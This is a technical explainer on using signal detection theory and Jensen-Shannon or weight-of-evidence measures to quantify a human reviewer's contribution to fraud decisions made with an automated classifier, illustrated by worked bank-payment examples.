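# Measuring how much information a human adds to decisions made with an automated classifier

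## The decision, the two observers and the terms needed

Many organisations use software to sort cases into suspicious and unsuspicious ones and leave the decision to a person. Banks do this with payments, hospitals with scans, and control rooms with machine faults. The person sees the software's classification, usually has some knowledge of her own, and decides what to do. Measuring how much information the human adds means working out how much of the evidence behind these decisions came from her and could not have come from the software.

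A bank employee reviews fraud alerts from a classifier, an automated system that labels each payment "signal" (fraud) or "noise" (honest). The classifier has labelled a large transfer "signal". The employee knows that the customer is renovating a house, has paid the same builder before, and telephoned last week to ask about transfer limits, so she lets the payment through. How much did she contribute to that decision?

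She had the last word, so one could credit her with the whole decision, but a person can have final authority over a decision and very little influence on it. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, point out that an operator may be free to override every decision of a system and still have only a minor effect on what happens. The difference matters most when something has gone wrong. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, begin with the Swiss bank UBS, which lost over $2 billion to unauthorised trading in 2011 after failing to act on a warning from its own risk systems. The chief executive and the co-heads of the equities team resigned. It is not obvious that people should always lose their jobs for disregarding a warning that proves correct, because anti-fraud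 systems also raise many false alerts, which somebody has to disregard.

### Two observers of one case

Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1950s, treats the employee and the classifier as observers that each reduce a case to one number, the strength of the evidence for a signal. The employee's number is her private observation, *e*, which summarizes all the evidence she has that does not come through the classifier. It varies even among cases of the same kind, because honest customers sometimes behave oddly and some thieves behave like honest customers.

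Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* sets out a standardised model in which observations from noise cases follow a bell curve centred at 0, and those from signal cases follow one centred at d′ (read "d prime"). Both curves have a standard deviation of 1, hence the name "equal-variance Gaussian model". The distance between the centres, d′, is the observer's sensitivity. At d′ = 0 the curves coincide and the observer cannot tell fraud from honest payments. At d′ = 1.5, a randomly chosen fraud looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest payment about 86% of the time, and at d′ = 2.0 about 92% of the time. An analyst has to estimate d′ from each observer's record, but the values here are assumed.

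Since the curves overlap, the observer needs a threshold, a level of evidence above which the answer is "signal". A signal above the threshold is a hit, and a signal below it is a miss. Noise above the threshold is a false alarm, and noise below it is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the area under the signal curve to the right of the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the corresponding area under the noise curve, so lowering the threshold raises both rates. A hit rate alone therefore reveals little about ability. A reviewer who stops half of all payments will catch more fraud than a colleague with the same d′ who stops fewer.

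### Where the threshold should lie

The best threshold depends on how common signals are and on what each kind of answer costs or earns. It is easiest to state as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the case is a signal than if it is noise. An observer who wants the highest expected payoff should answer "signal" when the likelihood ratio exceeds

β = [(1 − p) / p] × [(V_correct rejection − V_false alarm) / (V_hit − V_miss)]

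where p is the base rate, the proportion of cases that are signals before anyone has looked, and each V is the payoff for that outcome. Rare signals push β up. Expensive misses push it down. Landy's examples are airport baggage screeners and radiologists, for whom the two pull in opposite directions, since bombs and tumours are rare and missing one is disastrous.

The same tension appears in a numerical example from Douer and Meyer, which can be used to calculate every measure of the human's contribution. One case in five is a signal, so p = 0.2. The classifier has d′ = 2.0 and the human d′ = 1.5. Either correct answer earns 10, a false alarm loses 10 and a miss loses 20. (The paper prints the payoff for a miss as 20 in one place, but its calculation uses −20.) The base rate alone would put β at 0.8/0.2 = 4, and the payoffs multiply this by 20/30, which gives 2.67.

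The threshold on the observer's own scale is d′/2 + (ln β)/d′. For the classifier this is 1.49, and 69.5% of signals and 6.8% of noise cases lie above it. The employee working without the classifier would put her threshold at 1.40, with about 54% hits and 8% false alarms, both worse than the classifier's rates.

An equivalent rule uses the probability of a signal directly. In *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025), which simulates a human operator with the same Gaussian model, the operator answers "signal" once the probability reaches a cut-off that depends only on the costs. With the payoffs above, the cut-off is 20/(20 + 30) = 0.4, so the employee should stop any payment she thinks is at least 40% likely to be fraudulent, wherever her evidence came from.

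### Combining the label with the private observation

To arrive at that probability she has to put three things together: the base rate, the classifier's label and her own observation. Bayes' rule does this most simply in odds, the probability of a signal divided by the probability of noise:

posterior odds = prior odds × classifier's likelihood ratio × human's likelihood ratio

The prior odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The label "signal" appears on 69.5% of signals and 6.8% of noise cases, so its likelihood ratio is about 10.2. The label "noise" appears on 30.5% of signals and 93.2% of noise cases, so its likelihood ratio is about 0.33.

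The human's likelihood ratio is the height of the signal curve at *e* divided by the height of the noise curve there. The two bell curves differ only in their centres, so most of the expression cancels, and the natural logarithm of the ratio is

ln LR = d′e − d′²/2

This is a straight line that crosses zero at *e* = d′/2, which is 0.75 for the employee. An observation there favours neither state. Each further unit of *e* adds 1.5 to the logarithm, which multiplies the odds of fraud by about 4.5.

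Suppose her knowledge of the renovating customer amounts to e = −1.5, well below the value for a typical honest payment. Then ln LR = −2.25 − 1.125 = −3.375, and the likelihood ratio is 0.034. The odds of fraud based on the base rate and the label alone were 0.25 × 10.2 = 2.55, a probability of 72%. Her observation lowers the odds to 0.087, which gives a combined probability of 8%. Since this is far below 40%, she was right to let the payment go. About one in twelve payments with the same label and the same observation will still be fraud.

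Multiplying the ratios is valid only under conditional independence, which means that the employee's observation must be unrelated to the classifier's label among frauds, and also among honest payments. Across all payments the two will be related, because both depend on whether the payment is fraudulent, but the condition excludes any further connection. If the classifier and the employee both respond to the size of the transfer, multiplying the ratios counts the same evidence twice. Some overlap is likely in practice, and an analyst can look for it in cases later confirmed as fraudulent or honest.

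### Why the human needs two thresholds

The employee could do the full calculation for every payment, but she can reach the same decisions by keeping two thresholds for her own evidence and letting the classifier's label, which she sees first, determine which one applies. After "signal", fraud is more probable than the base rate, so weaker evidence from her should be enough, while after "noise" it is less probable and she should require stronger evidence. Robinson and Sorkin proposed this rule in 1985 as the contingent criterion model. According to *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017), it has become the usual account of how people work with a yes-or-no aid.

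Replacing the base rate in the formula for β with the probability of a signal after each label gives these values for the example:

| Situation | Probability of a signal before she looks | Likelihood ratio she needs | Threshold on *e* | Her hits | Her false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No classifier | 20% | 2.67 | 1.40 | 54% | 8% |
| After "signal" | 72% | 0.26 | −0.14 | 95% | 56% |
| After "noise" | 7.6% | 8.14 | 2.15 | 26% | 1.6% |

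When the classifier says "signal", her threshold lies slightly below zero, the centre of the noise curve. She should then stop a payment even when her own evidence is average for an honest customer, so she will stop more than half of the honest payments that carry an alert. This follows from the costs and the classifier's record, although it looks like deference. She should still overrule the alert if her observation is −1.5.

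*Calculating Optimal d' for Aided Conditions*, an online supplement to a study of aided detection, gives the formula for the pair's performance. The pair's hit rate is the average of the human's hit rates after each of the classifier's two labels, weighted by how often the classifier gives that label to a signal. This is 0.695 × 0.95 + 0.305 × 0.26, or about 74%. The same calculation for noise cases gives a false alarm rate of 5.3%. The pair catches more fraud than the classifier alone and raises fewer false alarms, even though the human is less sensitive than the classifier.

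The pair could do better than these figures. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled a human and an automated monitor watching partially correlated noisy channels, and found that the best alarm threshold for the machine alone is not the best for the two together. They observed that designers usually choose the threshold that is best for the machine alone. The example follows this common practice, though it is not ideal.

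### Uncertainty in bits

Probabilities describe a single case. For a long run of cases one needs an average, and information theory supplies it. Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty, from *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), is entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome known in advance has 0. A payment that is fraudulent with probability 0.2 has 0.72 bits, less than the coin because "honest" is already a good guess.

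Conditional entropy is the average uncertainty that remains about one variable once another is known. In the example, the classifier labels about 19% of payments "signal", which leaves 0.86 bits of uncertainty, and the other 81% "noise", which leaves 0.39 bits. The weighted average is 0.48 bits. An alert leaves the employee less certain than she was before it (0.86 bits of uncertainty against 0.72), because a 72% chance of fraud is closer to a coin toss than the 20% chance before it. However, Shannon showed that knowing one variable never raises the average uncertainty about another, and lowers it unless the two are independent.

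Mutual information is that reduction, here 0.72 − 0.48 = 0.24 bits per payment. A perfect classifier would provide the full 0.72 bits, and one that labelled payments at random would provide none.

### Four questions about the human's part

"How much of the decision was hers?" can now mean several things, and the answers need not agree.

It can mean her share in one decision, which here is how much of the 8% probability for this payment came from her observation rather than the label. This is the relevant question in an inquiry into a particular loss. Douer and Meyer note that entropy can't answer it, because a single past event gives one value of each variable and no distribution. The answer also depends heavily on what she observed. An observation of −1.5 or lower occurs in only about 5% of cases, so a large share on that occasion reveals little about her usual share.

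A manager deciding whether to keep human reviewers will want the incremental information instead, which is the average number of bits of uncertainty that the employee's observation removes once the classifier's label is known. It measures the employee's evidence over many payments, regardless of how well she uses it.

Her influence on the action, or action share, is the proportion of the variation in what she does that the label does not predict. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) calls this quantity responsibility. It can be high even when she adds no information. An employee who ignored every alert and decided by tossing a coin would have an action share of 100%, because the label would not help predict what she did.

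The final measure is decision value, the gain in expected payoff from her observation. The observation adds value only where it changes the decision. If her knowledge of a customer raises the probability of fraud from 72% to 95%, it removes most of the remaining uncertainty about that payment. But the bank gains nothing, because she would have stopped the payment anyway.

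## Estimating the human's and the classifier's sensitivity

A bank that wants to measure its own reviewers has to estimate the employee's and the classifier's sensitivities instead of assuming they are 1.5 and 2.0. To analyse a particular payment, it also needs a record of what the reviewer privately observed, which is much harder to obtain.

### Testing the human alone

To find the employee's d′, the bank gives her past payments whose true state it has already established, and hides the classifier's labels. Her hit rate H and false-alarm rate F on these payments give

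d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve with that proportion of the area below it. The same two rates locate her threshold. Its distance from the midpoint between the two curves is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], which is positive for someone reluctant to answer "fraud". The formulas apply to any observer that gives yes-or-no answers. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies them to language models, with a hit defined as acting when the model should act and a false alarm as acting when it should not.

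Suppose the employee reviews 100 frauds and 100 honest payments, and marks 77 of the frauds and 23 of the honest payments as fraudulent. The z values are 0.74 and −0.74, so d′ is 1.48 and c is 0.

Douer and Meyer did not have to estimate participants' sensitivity in their experiments, where people sorted rectangles by length, because they set it themselves through the overlap between the long and the short rectangles. The overlap fixes only the best d′ that anyone could reach, and a participant who misjudges lengths will fall short of it. A bank can't choose how closely fraudulent payments resemble honest ones, so it has to test people. It can still copy the experiments' practice block, which had 50 trials before the 50 that counted.

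Each reviewer needs a separate estimate of sensitivity because, as *The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments* explains, people differ both in how well they discriminate and in how readily they say "yes". Pooling their answers mixes the two. For example, if two reviewers both have a d′ of 1.5, but one sets her threshold half a standard deviation below the midpoint and the other half a standard deviation above it, their pooled answers give a d′ of only 1.33.

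### Perfect scores

A reviewer who catches every fraud in the test has a hit rate of 1, and z(1) is infinite, so analysts commonly use one of two corrections. The log-linear rule adds 0.5 to each of the four counts (hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections), whether or not any of them is zero. The 1/(2N) rule replaces a rate of 0 with 1/(2N) and a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of cases behind the rate, and leaves other rates unchanged. If a reviewer marks all 24 frauds and 3 of 24 honest payments as fraudulent, d′ is 3.13 under the log-linear rule and 3.19 under the 1/(2N) rule.

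The two rules do not always agree so well. Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values*, ran 10,000 simulated experiments for each combination of sensitivity, threshold and sample size. The log-linear rule was usually less biased and always erred on the low side, while the 1/(2N) rule could err in either direction. Suero, Privado and Botella (2017), in *Methods to estimate the variance of some indices*, nevertheless prefer to correct only the extreme rates, citing an objection that Hautus simulated unrealistically lax observers. The objection has some force. In one of his worst cases, the 1/(2N) rule gave an average d′ of 0.56 when the true value was 1, but that observer answered "signal" to 95% of noise cases, a rate no bank would accept from a reviewer. The choice matters less at ordinary thresholds, and the log-linear rule has the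 advantage that the direction of its error is known.

A regression model can avoid the correction. In *Disentangling the Relationship between Physician and Organizational Performance*, general practitioners decided whether to refer patients urgently from 24 positive and 24 negative descriptions. Some doctors had no hits or no false alarms, so the researchers added 0.5 to every count. They also fitted a regression that needs no such adjustment and accounts for repeated answers from the same doctor.

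### How precise the estimate is

The usual standard error of d′ is

SE = √{ H(1 − H) / [N_s φ(z(H))²] + F(1 − F) / [N_n φ(z(F))²] }

where N_s and N_n are the numbers of signal and noise cases, and φ is the height of the standard bell curve at the point in brackets. For 77 hits and 23 false alarms out of 100 each, it comes to 0.196, and the 95% interval for d′ runs from about 1.1 to 1.9. Halving the width would take 400 cases of each kind. This uncertainty carries over into every measure calculated from d′.

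The precision of a d′ estimate depends on the threshold as well as the number of cases. *The conditional approach to evaluating detection performance* (Schwarz, 2021) compares two results from 14 signal and 14 noise trials. With 10 hits and 4 false alarms, d′ is 1.13 and its standard error is 0.50. With 13 hits and 9 false alarms, d′ is almost the same at 1.10, but the standard error rises to 0.61 and the 95% interval includes zero. One would conclude that the first observer can tell signal from noise but withhold judgment on the second, only because the second says "yes" more often. In the fraud example, the standard error would be 0.22 instead of 0.20 if the employee used her best unaided threshold of 1.40.

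The formula becomes unreliable when there are few cases or when rates are near 0 or 1. Suero and colleagues compared three ways of estimating the variance and found that this formula can overstate it severely. They recommend Miller's method, which adds up the results for every possible number of hits and false alarms, weighted by their binomial probabilities. Schwarz proposes exact intervals for another measure of sensitivity, the odds of a "yes" on signal cases divided by the odds on noise cases. These intervals remain valid for very small samples, but the method doesn't estimate the threshold.

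### Two routes to the classifier's sensitivity

The classifier's sensitivity is easier to estimate because the bank can run it on thousands of old payments, provided its developers did not train it on them. With 2,000 frauds and 8,000 honest payments, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.04, a fifth of the employee's.

One way to estimate sensitivity is from the hit and false-alarm rates at the threshold in use. The rates of 69.5% and 6.8% give z values of 0.51 and −1.49, and the difference between them is a d′ of 2.0. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) uses this method to infer both d′ and the threshold from the observed error rates of production systems. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) notes that these rates may be available even when nobody knows the underlying distributions.

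The other way to estimate sensitivity requires the classifier's numerical scores. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold gives the ROC curve. The area under this curve, the AUC, is the probability that a random fraud scores higher than a random honest payment. In the equal-variance model, d′ = √2 × z(AUC). The 92% given earlier for a d′ of 2.0 is an AUC of 0.92.

The two routes disagree when the scores do not follow two bell curves of equal width. For example, if the scores of frauds spread 1.25 times as widely as those of honest payments and the AUC is still 0.92, the AUC still gives a d′ of 2.0, but the rates give 2.1 at a false-alarm rate of 6.8% and 2.3 at 1%. Human observers show a similar discrepancy. In the 11 datasets of *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time*, d′ from yes-or-no answers averaged 1.85, against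 1.43 for a measure based on confidence ratings that allows for unequal widths. The gap was larger for people with stricter thresholds. According to *Fairness On The Ground*, the threshold inferred from the error rates will be wrong if the scores have three peaks.

The rates at the threshold in use matter more than the AUC for measuring the human's contribution. The employee sees only a label, and the label's likelihood ratios, 10.2 and 0.33, can be calculated from those rates whatever the shape of the curves. The AUC is useful for predicting what would happen if the bank moved the threshold.

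### Recording the private observation

Nobody can observe *e* directly. The nearest substitute is a confidence rating that the employee gives before she sees the label. *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* describes a simple arrangement in which each yes-or-no answer comes with a confidence of one, two or three, which makes six classes. The test with 100 frauds and 100 honest payments might then produce these counts:

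| Her answer | Confidence | Frauds | Honest payments | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | High | 4 | 40 | 0.10 |
| Honest | Medium | 7 | 20 | 0.35 |
| Honest | Low | 12 | 17 | 0.71 |
| Fraud | Low | 17 | 12 | 1.4 |
| Fraud | Medium | 20 | 7 | 2.9 |
| Fraud | High | 40 | 4 | 10 |

The likelihood ratio for a rating is the proportion of frauds that received it divided by the proportion of honest payments that received it. This calibrates her ratings, because her record determines what "high confidence" means, however sure she feels. To convert a likelihood ratio back into an observation, we solve the earlier formula for *e* and get e = (ln LR)/d′ + d′/2. "Honest, high confidence" corresponds to an *e* of about −0.8.

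An analyst can also use the table to check the model. Each boundary between neighbouring classes can serve as a threshold, and the five resulting pairs of rates all give a d′ between 1.48 and 1.50. *Dissociating sensitivity from bias in the Mini Profile of Music Perception Skills* uses such agreement as evidence that the two curves are equally wide. Hautus points out that ratings also reduce the need for corrections, because an analyst can merge sparse classes.

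However, reducing observations to six classes loses a good deal of information. The employee's observation about the renovating customer was −1.5, which has a likelihood ratio of 0.034. On the six-class scale she could only answer "honest, high confidence", which has a ratio of 0.10, and the combined probability of fraud would be 20% instead of 8%. The ratio of 0.10 was also estimated from only four frauds. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.27, so the combined probability could be anywhere from 9% to 41%. The top of that range is above the 40% cut-off for stopping the payment.

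A rating from 0 to 100 preserves more detail. The analyst fits a logistic regression that predicts the log odds of fraud from the rating, then subtracts the log odds of fraud in the test set (zero if half the cases are frauds) from the prediction to get the log likelihood ratio. The regression uses all 200 cases to calibrate each rating, but it assumes that the log odds change linearly with the rating.

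If the employee sees the classifier's label before she gives her rating, an analyst may count the label twice. Suppose her own evidence is neutral, with a likelihood ratio of 1, and the label is "signal". She then rates fraud as 72% likely. An analyst who treats this rating as private evidence will credit her with the classifier's likelihood ratio of 10.2, and multiplying by the label's ratio again raises the combined probability to 96%. The analyst could divide the label out if the employee had combined the evidence by Bayes' rule, but participants in Douer and Meyer's experiments generally gave the label too little weight. It is safer to take ratings on a random sample of live payments and reveal the label only after the rating is saved. This changes the employee's usual routine, in which the label comes first, and committing to a rating early may make her slower to accept the label.

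After an accident there is usually no such rating. Douer and Meyer suggest that their measures could be applied to the UBS case, using the warning system's error rates and the employees' independent ability to detect fraud. An employee's ability describes her observations in general, but the measure for a single event also requires the value of *e* on that occasion. Douer and Meyer specify this value in their numerical example. In an inquiry, it would have to come from people who know how the case ended, including an employee who has good reason to remember her evidence as strong.

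Small errors in estimating *e* can change whether a decision is judged correct. With the label "signal", an *e* of −1.5 gives an 8% probability of fraud, −0.5 gives 28%, and 0 gives 45%. Letting the payment through was correct in the first two cases and wrong in the third. Notes and call records from the time help with the estimate. So would asking several colleagues to rate the same file without telling them the label or the outcome, although they would lack any information from unrecorded calls. The estimate of *e* should be a range, and so should any share calculated from it.

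### When the truth is known only for flagged cases

The tests above require cases whose true state is known, but banks mostly investigate the payments that their classifier flags. Among 10,000 payments with 2,000 frauds, a classifier might flag 1,390 of the frauds and 544 honest payments. If nobody examines the unflagged payments and the analyst counts them all as honest, the classifier appears to have caught every fraud. If customers later report half of the 610 missed frauds, the hit rate appears to be 82% and d′ 2.4, still well above the true d′ of 2.0.

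The bank can fix this by investigating a random sample of unflagged payments. It should find about 30 frauds in a sample of 400, which implies about 605 among all 8,066. The estimated hit rate is then 70%, with a 95% interval from about 63% to 78%, and d′ is between roughly 1.8 and 2.3. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from those 30 cases, so auditing more unflagged payments will reduce it more than further work on the flagged ones.

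The employee's d′ is less vulnerable. If her observations are conditionally independent of the label, she should do as well on flagged payments as on others, so the bank can test her on flagged payments alone, with the labels hidden. Without independence, flagged frauds and flagged honest payments may both look unusually suspicious to her. Her hit rate and false-alarm rate would then both rise, and her d′ could move in either direction.

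### When test cases differ from those in use

Test cases are often too easy because the frauds a bank has confirmed tend to be the ones somebody noticed. Suppose the employee has a d′ of 1.5 for conspicuous frauds but only 0.5 for subtle ones, and that 30% of frauds in daily work are subtle. With an unbiased threshold of 0.75, she would catch 77% of the conspicuous frauds and 40% of the subtle ones. Her d′ in daily work would then be about 1.17, but a test containing only conspicuous frauds would give 1.5. This is why frauds found in the audit of unflagged payments belong in the test set.

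Signals are also usually more common in tests than in use. Testing equal numbers of signals and non-signals measures d′ more precisely. If the same 200 cases were divided 40 to 160, to match the base rate of 20%, the standard error of the employee's d′ would rise from 0.20 to 0.25. Under the equal-variance model, the mix does not bias d′, because H and F are each calculated within one true state. But it does affect the threshold. An employee who knows that half the cases are frauds should lower her threshold from 1.40 to 0.48, which raises her hit rate from 54% to 85% and her false-alarm rate from 8% to 32%. The analyst should therefore take only d′ from the test, and use it with the base rate and payoffs of the real task to calculate the expected hit and false-alarm rates. The mix also changes how often the classifier's alerts are correct. Of the payments it labels "signal", 91% are frauds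 in a test set with equal numbers, compared with 72% at the base rate of 20%.

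## Calculating the human's share in one decision

An inquiry into a single payment examines one observation, one label and one action. Douer and Meyer devised a measure for this situation in their 2023 paper, partly with the law of damages in mind. Tort law generally follows an all-or-nothing rule, which treats a cause as certain if it is even slightly more likely than not and disregards it otherwise. The doctrine of comparative responsibility instead divides the damages among the parties in proportion to their contributions, which requires a number for each contribution.

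The measure applies when a person chooses the action after seeing the classifier's label. If the system acts without her, as when a car brakes automatically, Douer and Meyer set her contribution to zero.

### From three probabilities to a share

The calculation starts with three probabilities of a signal, each including the base rate. In the example, the classifier has labelled the payment "signal" and the employee has observed −1.5. The probability of fraud is 72% given the label alone, 8% given both the label and her observation, and just under 1% given her observation alone (odds of 0.25 × 0.034 = 0.0086).

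If the combined probability were still 72%, her observation would have added nothing to the label. The further it lies from 72%, and the closer to her own 1%, the more of it came from her. Douer and Meyer turn this into a ratio:

share = D(both, classifier) / [D(both, classifier) + D(both, human)]

where D is the distance between two probability distributions. The share is 0 when her observation leaves the classifier's probability unchanged, and 1 when the label leaves hers unchanged.

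They use the Jensen-Shannon distance for D, which takes four steps to calculate. Each probability becomes a pair, with fraud first and honest second, so "both" is P = (0.08, 0.92) and "classifier" is Q = (0.72, 0.28).

1. Average the two pairs. This gives M = (0.40, 0.60).
2. Measure how far each pair lies from the average with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(P, M) = Σ P log₂(P/M), where the sum runs over fraud and honest. The results are 0.379 bits for P and 0.301 bits for Q.
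3. Average these two divergences. The result, 0.340 bits, is the Jensen-Shannon divergence.
4. Take the square root, which is 0.583.

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to choose between the two distributions and then draws a payment from the chosen one. The divergence in step 3, 0.340 bits, is the average amount of information one gains about the coin toss by learning whether the payment is fraudulent. The divergence ranges from 0 bits, when the distributions are identical, to 1 bit, when they have no outcome in common.

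The same steps for "both" and "human" give a divergence of 0.025 bits and a distance of 0.159. The share is therefore 0.583 / (0.583 + 0.159), or 79%.

Without the square root in step 4, the share would be 93%. The square root is needed to satisfy the triangle inequality, the rule that the distance between two points through a third can't be shorter than the direct distance. The divergence breaks this rule in the example, because the direct distance from "classifier" to "human" is 0.48 bits, but the distance through "both" is only about 0.36. After taking square roots, the direct distance is 0.69 and the indirect one is 0.74. Douer and Meyer cite Endres and Schindelin's *A new metric for probability distributions* (2003) for this property.

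### Why the weaker observer has the larger share

The employee has a 79% share in this decision, despite being the less sensitive of the two observers, because sensitivity describes evidence over many cases and the employee's evidence in this case was unusually strong. An observation of −1.5 is about 29 times more probable for an honest payment than for a fraud, while the label "signal" is only 10 times more probable for a fraud than for an honest payment.

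The classifier's contribution is also limited, because its label shows only which side of the threshold its reading fell on. A "signal" label multiplies the odds by 10.2 whether the reading was barely suspicious or extreme. The employee's observation has no such limit. If the bank showed her the classifier's score instead of its label, an extreme score could outweigh her evidence, and her share would be smaller.

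In Douer and Meyer's version of the example, the case turns out to be a signal, and rejecting it as noise costs 20. The human's share is still 79%, because the formula measures how far her evidence moved the probability, whether or not it moved towards the truth. Her actual decision doesn't affect the share either. The formula uses the 8% probability that a perfectly rational person would have reached, so an employee who forgot the telephone call and obeyed the alert would get the same 79%. Douer and Meyer therefore describe the share as a benchmark for someone who combines the evidence optimally.

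### How the share varies with the evidence

With the sensitivities of the running example and the label "signal", the share changes as follows:

| Her observation | Likelihood ratio | Probability from her alone | Probability from both | Her share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 0.034 | 0.8% | 8% | 79% |
| 0 | 0.32 | 7.5% | 45% | 38% |
| 0.75 | 1 | 20% | 72% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 44% | 89% | 30% |
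| 3.0 | 29 | 88% | 98.7% | 64% |
| 4.5 | 277 | 98.6% | 99.9% | 85% |

The share is zero at 0.75, where her observation favours neither state. It rises on either side of that value because evidence for the label and evidence against it both count as contributions.

If an investigator can only place her observation between −1.5 and −0.5, the share lies between 79% and 56%. If the only remaining record is a rating of "honest, high confidence" on the six-class scale, which has an estimated likelihood ratio of 0.10, the share is 64%. The 95% interval for that ratio, 0.04 to 0.27, gives shares from 77% down to 43%.

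Douer and Meyer also varied the human's and the classifier's sensitivities (d′), each from 0.6 to 3.0, for observations from −1.5 to 4.5, with the classifier's label always "signal". At −1.5, the human's share is between 80% and 100% for most pairs of sensitivities, because an observation that low is strong evidence against a signal for nearly any observer. The exceptions combine a human with low sensitivity and a classifier with high sensitivity. For instance, when the human's d′ is 0.6 and the classifier's is 3.0, the formula gives a share of only 25%. At an observation of 0, the human's evidence is less conclusive, and the label should dominate for more pairs. When the observation strongly indicates a signal, the human's share rises with the human's sensitivity and falls with the classifier's.

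### When a better observer has a smaller share

Oddly, when the observation is 1.5, increasing the human's d′ from 0.6 to 3.0 first raises her share and then reduces it to zero. If the classifier's d′ is 2.0, her share rises from 22% to a maximum of 30% when her d′ is 1.5, then falls to 22% at 2.4 and 0 at 3.0.

The formula for the likelihood ratio, ln LR = d′e − d′²/2, explains why. For a fixed observation e of 1.5, ln LR rises until d′ reaches 1.5, then falls, returning to zero when d′ is twice the observation, or 3.0. At that point the observation is exactly halfway between her two curves, so she learns nothing from it about this payment.

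The arithmetic is right, but I would not read it as a comparison of how a worse and a better reviewer use the same evidence.

The meaning of an observation of 1.5 depends on the reviewer's d′. For a reviewer with a d′ of 1.5, the average fraud produces this value, and half of all frauds produce 1.5 or less. For a reviewer with a d′ of 3.0, only 7% of frauds produce a value that low.

Whether the observation should stay fixed depends on why d′ increased. If fraudsters became clumsier, frauds would lie further from honest payments, but the reviewer's judgment would be as noisy as before. The observation should then stay at 1.5, and a reading that far above the honest average is weaker evidence of fraud. If training instead halved the random error in her judgment, the same impression of the same payment would double to 3.0, because the observation is measured in standard deviations of that error.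 Her likelihood ratio would rise from 3.1 to 90 and her share from 30% to 77%. An organisation that wants to know what better reviewers would contribute should use the second comparison.

### Agreement, silence and small distances

The human's share is 50% when the label alone and the observation alone give the same probability, because the two distances are then equal. In the example, this happens at an observation of about 2.3, where each source alone gives a 72% probability of fraud and the two together give 96%.

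Douer and Meyer state the 50% rule without exceptions, but it does not apply when neither source is informative. All three probabilities then equal the base rate, both distances are zero, and the formula divides zero by zero, so the share is undefined. When both sources are almost uninformative, the share exists but means little. For example, a human likelihood ratio of 1.02 and a classifier ratio of 1.01 give the human a share of about 67%, even though the two sources together barely change the probability.

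For this reason Douer and Meyer recommend reporting the two distances along with the share. With the same observation of −1.5 but the label "noise", the classifier alone gives 7.6%, the human alone 0.8%, and both together 0.3%. Her share is 84%, higher than before, because "noise" is weaker evidence than "signal". Yet the distances are only 0.18 and 0.03, and all three probabilities are far below the 40% at which she should stop a payment, so she should make the same decision with either source alone as with both.

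### Weight of evidence as an alternative

The choice of distance has a large effect on the result. If D were the difference between two probabilities, the share in the main example would be 90% instead of 79%. Douer and Meyer support their choice, the Jensen-Shannon distance, by citing its use in genome comparison, machine learning and cybersecurity. That is a reason to trust its mathematical behaviour, but it doesn't show which scale is right for dividing credit between two sources.

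Changing the base rate shows the difficulty. Suppose four payments in five are fraudulent instead of one in five, while the label's likelihood ratio stays at 10.2 and the employee's at 0.034. The classifier alone then gives a 98% probability of fraud, the human alone 12%, and both together 58%. The distances are 0.435 and 0.425, so her share drops from 79% to 51%, although the evidence from both sources is the same.

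The classifier gets more credit for the same label at the higher base rate because multiplying the odds by a given factor moves a probability less when it is near 0 or 1. The label multiplies the odds by 10.2 at either base rate. At the lower one, this moves the probability from 0.8% to 8%, a distance of 0.16. At the higher one, it moves the probability from 12% to 58%, a distance of 0.42.

The weight of evidence is an existing measure that does not depend on the base rate. It is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, positive for evidence of fraud and negative for evidence of honesty. In *Weight of Evidence*, the statistician I. J. Good argues that it should depend only on the probability of the evidence given guilt and its probability given innocence. He objects to measuring support by differences between probabilities. Rises from 1/2 to 3/4 and from 3/4 to 1 are the same difference, but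 the second requires evidence that removes all doubt. The same rise from 0.9 would give 1.15, and a probability cannot exceed 1.

Alan Turing, with whom Good worked on codebreaking during the Second World War, named the unit of weight the ban, with the deciban as a tenth of it. One deciban multiplies the odds by about 5/4, which Good considered roughly the smallest change that human judgment can perceive. To find the decibans, take the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio and multiply by 10. Weights add where likelihood ratios multiply, so the whole example becomes a short sum:

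| Item | Decibans |
|---|---|
| Base rate (odds of 0.25) | −6.0 |
| Label "signal" | +10.1 |
| Her observation of −1.5 | −14.7 |
| Result (odds of 0.087) | −10.6 |

The human's share of the evidence is 14.7 / (14.7 + 10.1), or 59%. It remains 59% at a base rate of 0.8, where only the first and last rows change. The calculation uses Douer and Meyer's formula but measures distance in log odds. The distance from "both" to "classifier" then equals the weight of her observation, and the distance from "both" to "human" equals the weight of the label.

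The share has to be calculated from absolute values because the two pieces of evidence point in opposite directions. Together they moved the log odds by −4.6 decibans, and as shares of that net movement, the employee's contribution would be about 320% and the classifier's about −220%. Good compares weights of evidence to the weights in the scales of the goddess of justice. In those terms, the 59% can be read as the employee's share of the total weight in both pans.

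Putting the base rate on its own line is useful because even experts tend to neglect base rates when they interpret probabilities, as Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues note in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021). They use weight of evidence to divide a classifier's prediction among the features of a case. Most of the ten machine-learning practitioners they interviewed used the resulting tool successfully, though some struggled with the idea of a prior probability. Neglecting the base rate also makes it easy to misread a weight as a probability. *The ultimate issue error in scientific inference* (2024) equates 12 decibels, another name for the unit used here, with a probability of about 0.95. That is roughly right when the two hypotheses start out equally likely, but at a base rate of 0.2 the probability is only 0.80.

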